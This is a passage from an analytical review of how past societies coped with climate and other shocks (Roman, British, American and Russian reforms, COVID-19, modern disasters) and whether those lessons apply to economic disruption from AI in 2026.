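The federal government had little debt, but it also had little income, most of it from tariffs and taxes on particular goods, so it could not have paid for large welfare programmes. An income tax introduced shortly before the First World War changed this, and the war then pushed tax rates up.

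Reform took about three decades. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt helped settle a coal strike instead of taking the owners' side. A 1908 law made it easier for injured railway workers to claim compensation. In the 1930s, during the Great Depression, Franklin Roosevelt's government established a right to join unions and bargain collectively, and introduced pensions and unemployment insurance.

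Some of the richest employers supported parts of this. The banker J. P. Morgan encouraged the compromise of 1902. John D. Rockefeller Jr. let his employees elect representatives to negotiate with him, but only after people had died in the Colorado fighting, which involved mines he owned. Henry Ford doubled his factory workers' pay in 1914, although he opposed unions. The researchers see this as foresight, but it may also have been good business, since well-paid workers are less likely to quit or strike.

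The order of events makes it hard to say how much the reforms achieved. In the first years of the twentieth century, relative wages began to rise and the share of income going to the rich began to fall. Most of the reforms came later, so they may have strengthened this trend but can't have started it. Hoyer and his colleagues date the crisis to 1914–1939, after these changes had begun and after the Progressive Era, usually dated from about 1890 to 1914. They acknowledge that the First World War may also have interrupted the unrest.

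Part of the improvement came from keeping people out, which shows that a policy can make a country more stable while excluding some of the people who most need help. The Immigration Act of 1924 reduced competition for jobs by limiting immigration, and leading universities tightened their admissions, largely along class and ethnic lines. The researchers acknowledge that many communities of colour remained poor throughout.

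### Rome, Russia and the missing pressures

The other two averted crises were in the early Roman Republic, where commoners repeatedly protested against debt, military service and the power of noble families, and in Russia under Alexander II, who freed the serfs.

| Case | Period studied | Main reforms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | 494–287 BC | Debt relief, land, political offices for commoners | Civil violence from 133 BC |
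| England | 1819–1838 | Wider vote, factory laws | No revolution |
| Russia | 1855–1881 | End of serfdom, new courts, more schools | Revolution in 1917 |
| United States | 1914–1939 | Labour rights, income tax, pensions | Growing inequality from the 1970s |

Russia hardly belongs on the list of crises that ended in reform. The freed serfs had to pay for their freedom over many years, and many ended up with less or worse land than before. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and his dynasty fell in 1917. Hoyer and his colleagues concede that Russia probably delayed its crisis rather than avoiding it.

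In every case, at least one of the theory's three pressures was also weak or doubtful. Roman and British state finances seem to have been sound, Russian nobles were fairly united, and the evidence on American state finances is mixed. The researchers accept that these societies may have been under less pressure than those that broke down, but they did not calculate the full stress scores needed to check. They still argue that leaders' responses explain the mild outcomes more than lower pressure does. That is reasonable, but it remains a guess until someone compares the scores.

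All four states had also expanded by conquest in the decades before their crises. Rome could give citizens land taken from its neighbours, which made it easier to help the poor without taking much from the rich. Roman leaders also had reason to compromise with commoners because they needed them to fight in frequent wars. *When Collapse Wasn’t Inevitable*, the Complexity Science Hub's summary of the study, describes such outside factors alongside the reforms. A state that can't expand, or whose leaders don't need a large army, might find reform much harder.

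### Unpredictable outcomes and firm advice

Based on these cases, the policy brief recommends that governments reverse growing inequality and strengthen their ability to tax and administer, and that the rich and powerful give up some short-term gains for long-term stability. All five of its authors also worked on the database study, which found that the consequences of crises were largely unpredictable.

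Both positions can be true, since size, religion and date may predict very little while the decisions people make during a crisis matter a great deal. In the institute's summary, Hoyer says the pressures are often predictable but "the outcomes are not predetermined". To support the advice, though, the researchers would have to show that these particular decisions usually led to better outcomes, and they can't do that with four cases chosen because they ended well.

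Luck alone would produce some mild crises. If each of the 15 consequences had a 30% chance of happening in any crisis, whatever anyone did, about 3.5% of crises, or about six out of 168, would have no more than one of them. A historian who studied those six could probably find a sensible reform or a far-sighted minister in most of them. FJehn says the real severity scores roughly follow a bell curve, which independent chances would also tend to produce.

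The database also contains some evidence against the advice. If reform usually kept crises mild, there should have been more reform in mild crises than in severe ones, but FJehn reports no correlation between reform and severity. This isn't conclusive, because severe crises may also force governments to reform afterwards, and the two effects could cancel out. FJehn also reports that states with more complex administrations reformed less often. A government can be good at collecting taxes without many layers of officials, but the finding is a reason for caution about expanding the bureaucracy as a general remedy.

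The recommendation about the elite has the most support from the case studies. In Britain and America, some powerful people accepted reforms that required them to give something up, while the Mamluks took more from a shrinking population. But the researchers don't examine in the same detail any crisis in which leaders made serious concessions and the state fell anyway. Such cases would be the best evidence against their argument. To find them, coders could record how leaders responded in all 168 crises without knowing how each one ended, then compare the responses with the outcomes.

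## What the cases agree on, and how much the evidence can bear

The studies of past crises seem to contradict one another partly because they measured different things. For example, Peregrine looked for changes in community life within about twenty years of an eruption, while Lawrence and his colleagues measured how long settlements stayed occupied. The table compares the seven main studies.

| Cases | Shock | Outcome measured | Tested against | Result |
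|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 societies after 536 | Volcanic cooling | Social change | Inclusive governance | Less change under inclusive rule; moderate but very imprecise |
| Three societies in the US Southwest | Drought and floods | Severity of the ending | Rigidity | Worse endings for more rigid societies; very weak |
| Ten periods in the Low Countries | Floods | Flood damage and deaths | Inequality, and whether institutions suited it | No clear pattern for inequality; some support for suitable institutions |
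| 16 regions | Any fall in population | Depth of the fall, and recovery | Frequency of downturns | Smaller falls and better recovery; strong, but partly produced by the scoring |
| 30 premodern states | Not recorded | Regime's lifespan, severity of decline | Good government | Similar lifespans; harder falls, in a small sample |
| About 860 settlements | Not recorded | Years of occupation | Inequality in house size | Slightly longer occupation in unequal places; very weak |
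| 168 crises | Mixed | Number of harmful consequences | Territory, religion, administration, date | Little predictive power |

### Where the studies agree

Societies in which more people took part in government tended to suffer less disruption. Peregrine found this in three overlapping samples. Blanton and his colleagues used different sources and found somewhat fewer rebellions and succession crises in better-governed states, although their governance score also covers public services and honest administration. Other archaeologists found that collectively governed cities in Mesoamerica lasted longer. These links are not strong, but none of the seven studies found that sharing power made a society easier to disrupt.

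The researchers also mostly agree that the size of a shock doesn't decide the outcome. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that environmental forces alone can never explain what happened. *Climate change has toppled some civilizations but not others* (2024), from the news site Grist, describes a study of 2,000 years of Chinese history in which dynasties survived some of the largest volcanic eruptions, including those of 1600 and 1815. So something else must matter, but it could be wealth, geography or luck as easily as governance.

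*Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (Degroot et al., 2021) identified five ways populations survived climatic pressure. The University of Arizona lists them as exploiting new opportunities, relying on resilient energy systems, trading, responding effectively to disasters and migrating. Inclusive governance is not on the list. It could still help people do these things, since a family can migrate more easily if its rulers let it leave. But Dutch whalers and Baltic grain merchants adapted to the cold without first gaining wider political participation.

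### Different kinds of success

Egypt after the Black Death shows how much the choice of outcome matters. A study of regimes or towns would probably count Egypt as resilient, since the Mamluks stayed in power and people never abandoned Cairo, but a study of population or welfare would count it as a disaster. Peregrine's index combines several outcomes, so Egypt's score would depend on how far the stable ones offset the bad ones.

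Differences in what the studies measured explain much of the disagreement over longevity, severity and inequality. Good government went with longer lives for cities in Mesoamerica but not for regimes in the sample of 30 states. Both findings can hold because a city can outlast many regimes. Kemp's argument is likewise compatible with the house-size study, since the first concerns states and the second towns. Severity is a separate outcome from longevity, and Blanton and his colleagues studied it only in states that had already fallen.

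One disagreement about inequality is harder to reconcile. Haldon, Binois-Roman and colleagues, in *Between resilience and adaptation*, report that societies with more inequality at the start of a crisis were less resilient as a whole and more likely to break down afterwards. But in the Low Countries, equal and unequal societies both coped if their institutions suited them, and Soens suggests that a rich elite may even have helped production restart. Both conclusions are about whether the wider system recovered, so they conflict. Both come from case studies that historians selected, and nobody has tested them on a common sample.

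### Neighbours, hindsight and a small circle of researchers

Neighbouring societies copy one another's crops, gods and ways of governing, so they are not independent tests of a theory. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Suppose a sample of 20 societies is made up of five groups of four identical neighbours. It then contains only five independent cases, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant, instead of 0.44. Real neighbours differ, so the problem is less severe. Peregrine also took most of his societies from a world sample designed to reduce it. The Low Countries comparison is more vulnerable, because its ten periods come from three regions, and dikes and landowners carried over from one period to the next.

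Hindsight can bias researchers who judge a society's institutions knowing how it ended, as they did in the Southwest and the Low Countries. The house-size and radiocarbon studies largely avoid this problem, because knowing what happened to the residents doesn't change the measured area of a floor. But floor areas and radiocarbon dates are poor evidence of who took part in decisions, so these studies are the least useful for judging inclusive governance.

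Much of the evidence on governance also comes from a few people. Richard Blanton, Stephen Kowalewski, Gary Feinman and Peter Peregrine together devised the model behind the corporate/exclusionary index. Peregrine later wrote the studies that apply it to disasters, and the other three, with Lane Fargher, wrote the study of how 30 states fell. Researchers who share assumptions can also share mistakes, so these studies are weaker evidence than the same number by unconnected teams. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the finding that well-governed states fell harder is unlikely to be what the researchers hoped for.

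Citations can make the support look broader than it is. *Coupled insights from the palaeoenvironmental, historical and archaeological archives* (Allen, Reide and colleagues, 2022) argues that diversity and inclusion can reduce vulnerability to abrupt change. Jehn, in a blog post on participation and collapse, says this can be seen as independent verification of Peregrine's results. However, the paper is mainly a review of existing literature, including Peregrine's work.

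### Uncertain dates and uneven weather

To argue that a drought caused a collapse, researchers must at least know that the drought came first. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2022), in *The history of climate and society*, explain that most tree-ring records cover only the last thousand years or less and come from the Northern Hemisphere. Marine sediments go back much further, but their dates can be wrong by hundreds of years. Suppose a drought began sometime between 850 and 950, and people left a nearby town sometime between 870 and 930. The drought may have started up to 80 years before they left or up to 80 years after.

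Even a well-dated shock can affect neighbours differently. *Climate and society in European history*, a review of 165 studies by Ljungqvist, Seim and Huhtamaa, reports that the great drought of 1540 did not harm Switzerland's grain or wine harvests but devastated its herds. A researcher who gave all of Switzerland one score for how it fared that year would be wrong about either the grain farmers or the herders.

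### Too many catastrophes

Researchers have also paid far more attention to disasters than to societies that coped. Grist's *Did climate change cause societies to collapse* reports that Degroot and his co-workers reviewed 168 studies of the Little Ice Age in Europe, published in the previous 20 years, and found that 77% emphasized catastrophe and only 10% focused on resilience. Ljungqvist and his colleagues likewise found too much attention to crises and extremely cold periods. The 77% covers only one continent and one cold period, though it is sometimes quoted as if it covered all research on climate and society. It also doesn't show that the catastrophes were imaginary, since historians may write about famines because there were many.

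This imbalance clearly exaggerates how often climate shocks destroyed societies. It could also distort comparisons between kinds of government, though that is less certain. Not Even Past's *Understanding resilience in the history of climate change* argues that historians have favoured periods when harvests failed in farming empires. If so, they have written more about hunger and revolt under emperors than about hunger in leagues of villages, which would be another reason the troubles of exclusionary societies are easier to see.

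Large datasets don't solve this if researchers use them uncritically. *Climate and society in long-term perspective* (Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues, 2019) examined 23 articles in leading journals that used historical data to link climate to war, plague or farm output. Sixteen did not discuss the limits of the documents behind the data, and sixteen took no account of the particular societies the data came from. The articles that ignored this social context were cited 3.6 times as often as the average for similar papers, compared with 0.8 times for the others. This isn't direct evidence against the seven studies, but it is a good reason not to assume that a widely cited result is reliable.

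### Modern disasters

Recent disasters are a useful check because officials record them as they happen, usually with reliable dates. In *Governing Natural Disaster* (2014), the sociologist Thunghong Lin compared 150 countries between 1995 and 2009. Lin argues that leaders who face competitive elections have more reason to protect people, but need a capable state to do it.

According to Jehn, Lin counted the people killed, injured, made homeless or otherwise harmed by disasters. Earthquakes, storms and floods each affected fewer people in democracies and in countries with more state capacity. State capacity helped more in democracies. That makes sense, because a government needs money to build flood defences, and an elected government may be more willing than a dictator to spend it on them.

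Lin measured state capacity crudely, by government spending as a share of the economy. A government that spends 40% of an economy worth $1,000 per person spends $400 per person. One that spends 20% of an economy worth $50,000 per person spends $10,000 per person but scores half as high.

Other research broadly agrees that state capacity matters but is less clear about democracy. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) argues that a government with little ability to raise taxes and complete public works leaves its people more exposed, and cites several studies that link corruption to vulnerability. *Gimme Shelter* adds that democratic institutions are not enough where officials are corrupt or incompetent. The study of 57 countries that van Bavel and his co-workers cite found fewer deaths in more democratic and more equal countries. But in *Can we prevent disasters using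 socioeconomic and political policy tools*, which covers 224 countries, Tselios and Tompkins found that socioeconomic factors, such as national income, mattered more than political ones to how likely disasters were. They didn't study how many people each disaster harmed, so their finding doesn't directly contradict Lin.

The state also survived most of these disasters. They are good evidence about who gets warned, rescued and rehoused after a storm, but much weaker evidence about what holds a society together when its government may fall. Jehn found no research that directly relates democracy to societal collapse, probably because no modern democracy has gone through such a collapse.

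### Peregrine's prediction about COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a rare test of a prediction made in advance. Peregrine expected societies with more bridging ties, those between different groups, to cope better with the pandemic's social, economic and political upheavals. But a team that later studied people's wider ability to cope told Macalester College in an interview that most pandemic research on social ties had looked at health outcomes such as infections and hospital admissions.

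*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of the health studies, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. It first estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with average income, population density, altitude and seasonal risk. It then tested 28 national traits one at a time, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

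Countries had significantly fewer infections where more people trusted one another or their government, and where there was less corruption. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13%. Democracy, income inequality, government effectiveness and the official indices of pandemic preparedness had no significant link with infections.

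Trust did not predict the share of infected people who died, but it could still have saved lives by reducing infections. In a country of 10 million where 40% of people catch the virus and 0.34% of those infected die, the virus kills 13,600 people. If trust reduces the share infected to 30% and the death rate among them stays the same, it kills 10,200.

The infection figures are rough estimates. The estimate for Afghanistan was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. The answer also depends on how researchers measure trust. *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* found a link between trust and deaths using some measures but not others. It also notes that people's trust changed during the pandemic depending on how well they thought their government was doing, so some of the trust may have been a result of success, although this is less of a problem for surveys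 from before 2020.

Trust also differs from bridging ties, since a person can believe that most people are honest without knowing anyone outside their own class or religion. Bollyky and colleagues say they could not identify which kinds of ties mattered most. Local studies that measured ties more directly had mixed results. *Social capital's impact on COVID-19 outcomes at local levels* found few positive tests in parts of Manhattan with strong bridging ties, but many in Staten Island, despite strong ties of every kind. Across New York City, bridging ties were associated with more spread. *The dual effect of social ties on COVID-19 spread in Japan* found more deaths in places with strong ties to authority but few local ties between residents. That fits Peregrine's doubts about relying on higher authority, but local ties include ties within groups as well as between them.

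A contagious disease may be an unfair test of the theory. After a failed harvest, friends in the next village can send grain. In a pandemic they can send advice and medicine, but their visits can also spread the virus.

### Democracy, state capacity and excess deaths

Some governments did not count COVID-19 deaths honestly, so researchers prefer to use excess deaths, the number of deaths from any cause above what is normal for the period. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data* found that democracies reported far more COVID-19 deaths than autocracies, but mainly because autocracies underreported theirs. Early claims that autocracies had handled the pandemic better were therefore unreliable.

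Even after correcting for the false advantage of autocracies, it isn't clear that democracies did better. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, includes a study of 185 countries in which democracy was associated with less spread of the virus in rich countries and more in poor ones. This could be because democracy helps only where the state can act, as Lin's results suggest, but rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, including how many people they test.

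State capacity predicted pandemic outcomes better than democracy did in several studies. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* (Bosancianu, Hilbig and colleagues, 2020) found early in the pandemic that state capacity mattered more for deaths than governments' accountability to their citizens. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) also linked effective states to better health outcomes after controlling for other factors. The Niskanen Center extended the 177-country study with more data and found a larger role for state capacity than the original had. Jehn cites another study in which state capacity was one of the few factors that reduced excess deaths.

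Peregrine's prediction therefore has only partial support. Trust probably helped people avoid infection, but the evidence on bridging ties is mixed, and few researchers have tested the prediction against the wider upheavals Peregrine had in mind.

### Grading the claims

A claim is well supported here if several independent teams have found it using different data. It is suggestive if the evidence mostly points one way but comes from few cases or few researchers. It is unsupported, though it may still be true, if the evidence is missing or points both ways.

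The evidence that inclusive governance reduces disruption after a shock is suggestive. Peregrine's results agree with one another and with Lin's, and the explanation is plausible. But the ancient evidence comes largely from one researcher with small samples, and democracy had no consistent effect during the pandemic. The evidence as a whole doesn't support the stronger claim that inclusive societies last longer. The more inclusive Mesoamerican cities did, but the 30 states show no clear difference.

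The evidence does not support a general rule that low inequality makes societies resilient. Haldon and his colleagues found that it helped, as did the 57-country study, but inequality did not predict conflict in Peregrine's data, flood damage in the Low Countries or infections in the pandemic. Inequality may still have mattered indirectly during the pandemic, since people in more unequal countries tended to trust one another less. The evidence that the poor suffer most in a shock is much better, and includes household records of who drowned in Groningen and Esens. That is a strong reason to care about inequality even if unequal states survive just as often.

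The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that flexibility helps societies survive shocks. *Social science perspectives on drivers of and responses to global climate change* describes comparisons of the Southwest with the North Atlantic, in which successful societies had varied food sources, stores and the option to move. It also says that heavy commitment to fixed works such as irrigation often caused trouble later. The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers usually judge flexibility after the shock, when it is tempting to call any survivor flexible. Peregrine's results don't solve this problem, because he measured flexibility by political participation, and using them to support both inclusion and flexibility would count the same evidence twice.

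State capacity has the best evidence of the four. There is good evidence that it protects people in modern disasters, although its effect is hard to separate from that of national wealth, and the 177-country study found no such link. The evidence for premodern societies is only suggestive. Capacity helps only if rulers use it to protect people, as the early Qing did with their granaries and the Mamluks did not.

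## How an AI shock differs from a climate shock

A finding about past shocks applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it still works. Public granaries helped by keeping people alive until the next harvest. Unemployment insurance works the same way for someone who finds a new job within six months, but someone whose whole occupation has disappeared has no job of that kind to return to.

To apply a historical finding to AI, a researcher therefore has to break the mechanism behind it into steps, work out what each step requires, and check whether the new case meets those requirements. Superficial differences don't matter. A dike and a computer program have little in common, but the people who decide on repairs will probably neglect either one if they lose nothing when it fails.

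The differences between AI and climate shocks add a second doubt to evidence that is already weak. Suppose there is a 70% chance that inclusive governance helped past societies through shocks and, if it did, a 50% chance that the same mechanism works for AI. The chance that both are true is then 35%. Inclusive governance could still help with AI for other reasons, but the archaeology wouldn't be evidence for them.

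*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a diary study of 109 adults in Colombia, who felt less distress during a COVID-19 lockdown on days when they felt more connected to others. But it says that only studies of AI can show how strongly the same mechanism works when automated systems cause the disruption.

### The disruption in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had done little visible damage to the American job market as a whole. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). People leave the labour force for many reasons, including retirement and study, so these figures are weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

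*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists have counted about 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. A monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, though many will end when the buildings are finished.

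The layoff count may include cuts that would have happened anyway, since blaming AI can sound better to investors than blaming weak sales. It also misses hiring freezes, which would hurt young people first. The Miami Herald cites a June 2026 survey in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring, and puts unemployment among Generation Z at 8.3%, about twice the national rate. But young workers usually have higher unemployment, so AI may explain only a small part of the gap. In August, Goldman's researchers described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

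AI research is changing much faster. OpenAI measures how often its coding agents (AI systems that do programming work) finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

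Mathematics changed just as quickly. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, nearly all of whom answered before the October release. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey was informal, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it. It also recorded only what people expected to do, so it doesn't show how many left.

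AI is probably already a shock to mathematics, because the field changed in about five months, much less time than the five years a doctorate often takes. It is not yet a shock to American employment as a whole.

### A cause that people control

The eruption of 536 was a natural experiment because nobody chose its timing. But AI companies choose when to train and release their systems, and governments can restrain them. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People can therefore slow an AI shock. Nobody could slow past climate shocks, so studies of them offer no evidence about how well this would work.

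Many companies and governments share this control, which makes it harder to use. If two companies would both like another year for testing, but each would lose its customers by waiting alone, both will probably release early. The taxpayers in Blanton and Fargher's research faced the same problem, since each household did best if the others paid and it didn't. That research, on how states won people's cooperation, may be more relevant here than anything known about surviving the cold.

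Most countries have even less control. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, distinguishes crises that begin with an unexpected event from those that build up within a society. One of his examples of the first kind is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where European diseases reached some societies well before any European did. A country without an AI industry can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but it can't do much about how fast the technology improves. For the United States, whose companies are building the technology, AI looks more like a change from within, as factories were for industrial Britain.

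Because people control how AI is adopted, it will also be harder to learn afterward what helped societies cope with it. If countries with inclusive governments come through well, it may be because they adopted AI more slowly or were richer to begin with, rather than because of their governments.

### More output, less bargaining power

A failed harvest makes a society poorer, whereas AI can make it richer and still weaken most workers' bargaining position. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who process 1,000 claims a day. If they strike, claims pile up, so the insurer has reason to offer a raise. A few years later, ten clerks using AI process 2,000 claims a day. If those ten strike, their managers may be able to run the software until replacements arrive.

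One young mathematician in the survey feared that universities would compare hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year with giving a professor $2,000 worth of AI use. If the AI does the job nearly as well, the postdoc has little bargaining power.

After the Black Death, the surviving workers in England gained bargaining power because labor was scarce. A technology that replaces workers could weaken their bargaining power, so shocks that kill workers are a poor guide to its effect on wages.

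The loss of bargaining power isn't certain and may not affect everyone. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. This helps beginners looking for work but makes experienced agents easier to replace. Wages could also rise if AI makes services so cheap that demand for the remaining human work grows.

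The extra wealth from AI is an advantage that a drought doesn't offer. Davies notes that Tainter thought societies most often averted a crisis by finding new resources or gaining them through innovation, and AI could be such an innovation. Whether the wealth reaches people who lose their jobs will depend partly on whether governments can tax it.

### No return to normal

Most climate shocks end. Even the great drought at Mesa Verde lasted only about 23 years. Companies won't forget how to build AI, so people can't wait for an AI shock to end.

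Earlier automation was also hard to reverse. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the economist Joseph Briggs' research on routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator. The share of Americans in these jobs stayed stable while the economy grew, dropped sharply in recessions, and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

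Companies seem to put off automation while business is good, then do a lot of it at once when business turns bad. The calm of late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects will be gradual. A recession could cause several years' worth of job losses within months, even if the technology improved steadily.

A permanent change also requires a different measure of success. Peregrine counted societies as more resilient the less they changed, which makes sense for a temporary shock like the cold of 536. But if AI permanently changes how people earn a living, a society that stays the same may only be delaying an adjustment it will have to make anyway. The Low Countries, where the land sank steadily, are a better parallel for that kind of change.

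### Nowhere to move to

Many people survived past shocks by leaving, as the farmers of Mesa Verde did. Davies argues that separation between regions used to limit the damage, because one civilisation could suffer a crisis while others were unaffected. Today the world's economies depend on one another so heavily that he treats them as a single system. He thinks a general crisis is less likely than regional ones used to be, but would be much worse. He considers recovery from a complete collapse unlikely.

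The argument about recovery is plausible, but nobody can check it against a past case, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed. Close connections also help in smaller crises, as Amsterdam's grain trade did.

Moving abroad helps less against AI than it did against drought. A translator who loses work to software in Madrid will find the same software in Buenos Aires. Changing occupation may be a better equivalent of migration, because AI spreads unevenly across industries. About 25% of American establishments use it, but in computing and publishing more than 60% do. However, it is hard for a 50-year-old designer to become an electrician, and the change may not help for long if AI spreads to the new trade too.

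Many organisations also rely on the same few AI systems. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), which is mainly about environmental harm, notes that a small number of models and datasets dominate the field. A fault in one model could affect a thousand hospitals that use it on the same day, whereas villages with separate granaries would rarely all lose their grain at once.

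### A shock that people can aim

Droughts and plagues can shift power between groups, but people can deliberately use AI against one another, which they can't do with a drought.

A government that wants to stop a protest has traditionally needed large numbers of police, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse or warn the organisers. If software can read millions of messages and pick out the organisers, the government needs far fewer people and depends less on their consent. Large firms could gain power over their staff in much the same way. But cheap AI could also let a local journalist search 10,000 pages of public accounts in an afternoon, so AI doesn't have to favour those who already have power.

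Unlike a climate shock, an AI shock can involve attackers. A storm breaks whatever stretch of dike it happens to hit, and villagers can learn from the damage. A criminal or hostile state looks for the weakest point in a society's defenses and tries another once the first is repaired. Experience is therefore less useful against attackers than against floods, especially if the attackers' tools improve every few months. Defenders can also use AI to find the weak points first, and it isn't clear which side will benefit more.

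An AI shock that somebody directs is more like a conquest or a coup than a cold summer. Most of the comparisons of climate shocks treat conquests and coups only as possible consequences of the shock, so they offer little guidance on how to survive a directed one.

### Decades of reform, years of AI

| Change | Time it took or may take |
|---|---|
| Start of the volcanic cooling of 536 | Months |
| Collapse of a civilisation, according to Davies | Usually 70 to 200 years |
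| From Peterloo to votes for many working men in British towns | 48 years |
| Main American labour and welfare reforms | About 30 years |
| Displacement of up to 9% of American workers, in Goldman's forecast | About 10 years |
| From OpenAI's automated "research intern" to an automated researcher, if it meets its target | About 18 months |

The last two rows are forecasts of different things. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a capability, an automated researcher. Goldman's forecast covers the effects on workers, and it assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. An automated researcher could exist for years before most offices changed much.

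Still, the mismatch between how fast AI could displace workers and how slowly governments might respond is worrying. If AI displaced 15 million workers over ten years and governments took 30 years to respond, as they did during industrialisation, most of those workers would be near retirement or past it when help arrived. Governments can act faster. In 2020 many paid emergency support within weeks of the first lockdowns, but those payments were temporary and few powerful people opposed them. The nineteenth-century reforms took so long partly because they required employers and landowners to give up power.

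Some researchers doubt that AI will move as fast as forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being beyond human control. With Rishi Bommasani, they have since argued that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

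The opposing view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would remove such obstacles. It might design a clinical trial that takes weeks, or find a treatment so effective that regulators hurry to approve it. Competition could also remove obstacles without superintelligence. A law firm that refuses to change can't slow the adoption of AI for long if its clients go to a new firm that uses AI for everything.

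The evidence so far supports each view in different places. Only a quarter of American establishments use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that organisations do slow its spread. But adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. AI faces few such obstacles in mathematics, since a proof needs no factory or licence and a computer can often check it. Change over the next few years will most likely be very uneven, with some professions transformed before their institutions can respond and others barely affected. Automated AI research could change this pattern by speeding up everything else, though even OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of what agents can do.

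Slow institutions don't always protect a society. Slow approval of a medical AI system may give hospitals time to prepare, but a university that takes ten years to change its courses may train students for jobs that no longer exist. That is closer to the Hohokam's rigidity than to a buffer. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and want serious institutional reform as well as time.

### Which mechanisms still work

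The lesson about shared burdens is probably the one that carries over best from climate shocks to AI. The dikes of Groningen decayed when the owners who could afford repairs had little to gain from them. This lesson depends only on people looking after what they stand to lose, which company directors do as much as landlords did. The owners of an AI company may keep most of the profits from a risky system while strangers bear most of the harm. If Groningen is any guide, such companies will spend too little on safety unless somebody makes them share the losses.

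Information from below should also help within organisations. Farmers were often the first to see that a canal was leaking, and nurses may be the first to see that a hospital's AI gives bad advice. But this works only if staff can recognise a mistake and have someone to tell. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays less accurately when they received wrong advice, whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. Staff who have relied on AI for years may be even worse at spotting its errors.

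The same mechanism might work in reverse in politics. A king who knew little about distant villages had a reason to listen to their elders. A modern autocrat could use AI to learn what people want, and who is angry, without giving anyone a say. He might then respond better to a food shortage than a badly informed ruler would, but he would have one less reason to include people in government.

Buffers help with an AI shock only when the losses are temporary. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. A family with six months of savings can manage an extra five weeks, but if the job never returns, the savings only postpone the problem. A granary also protects against shortage, whereas an economy with advanced AI may produce plenty every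 year. Its difficulty would be sharing the output, which a larger store doesn't solve.

Migration is mostly not a way out of an AI shock, but it still helps to avoid commitments that make it hard to change course. The farmers at Zuni, with their smaller waterworks, could adjust more easily than the Hohokam could. Similarly, a hospital can keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a week, and Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for periods when the tool is unavailable. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money at first, but it gradually loses this option, and in fifteen years it may have no experienced staff to take over if the system fails.

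Experience of earlier shocks is less likely to help with AI than it was with climate. A village that had lived through three droughts knew roughly what a fourth would be like. An office that has learned the typical mistakes of one AI system may be using a very different one a year later. Small failures could still be useful for learning general habits, such as checking important results by hand.

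Many rulers came to share power because they needed their subjects' cooperation, and this is the mechanism that AI is most likely to reverse. Roman nobles made concessions to commoners partly because they needed soldiers and the commoners could refuse to fight. A government that used AI to run most of its weapons and offices would have much less to fear from such a refusal.

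## Who funds the state: ancient revenue and AI's effect on the tax base

Most of the evidence so far is about whether inclusive governance helps a society survive a shock, but AI also raises the question of whether inclusive governance would itself survive. The most relevant archaeological finding comes from the 40 cases that Feinman and colleagues scored for autocracy. Rulers with their own income, such as from mines or trade routes, usually shared less power than rulers who lived on their people's taxes. Several writers on AI fear that machines could similarly free modern governments from depending on their people.

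### Tikal and Teotihuacan on the autocracy index

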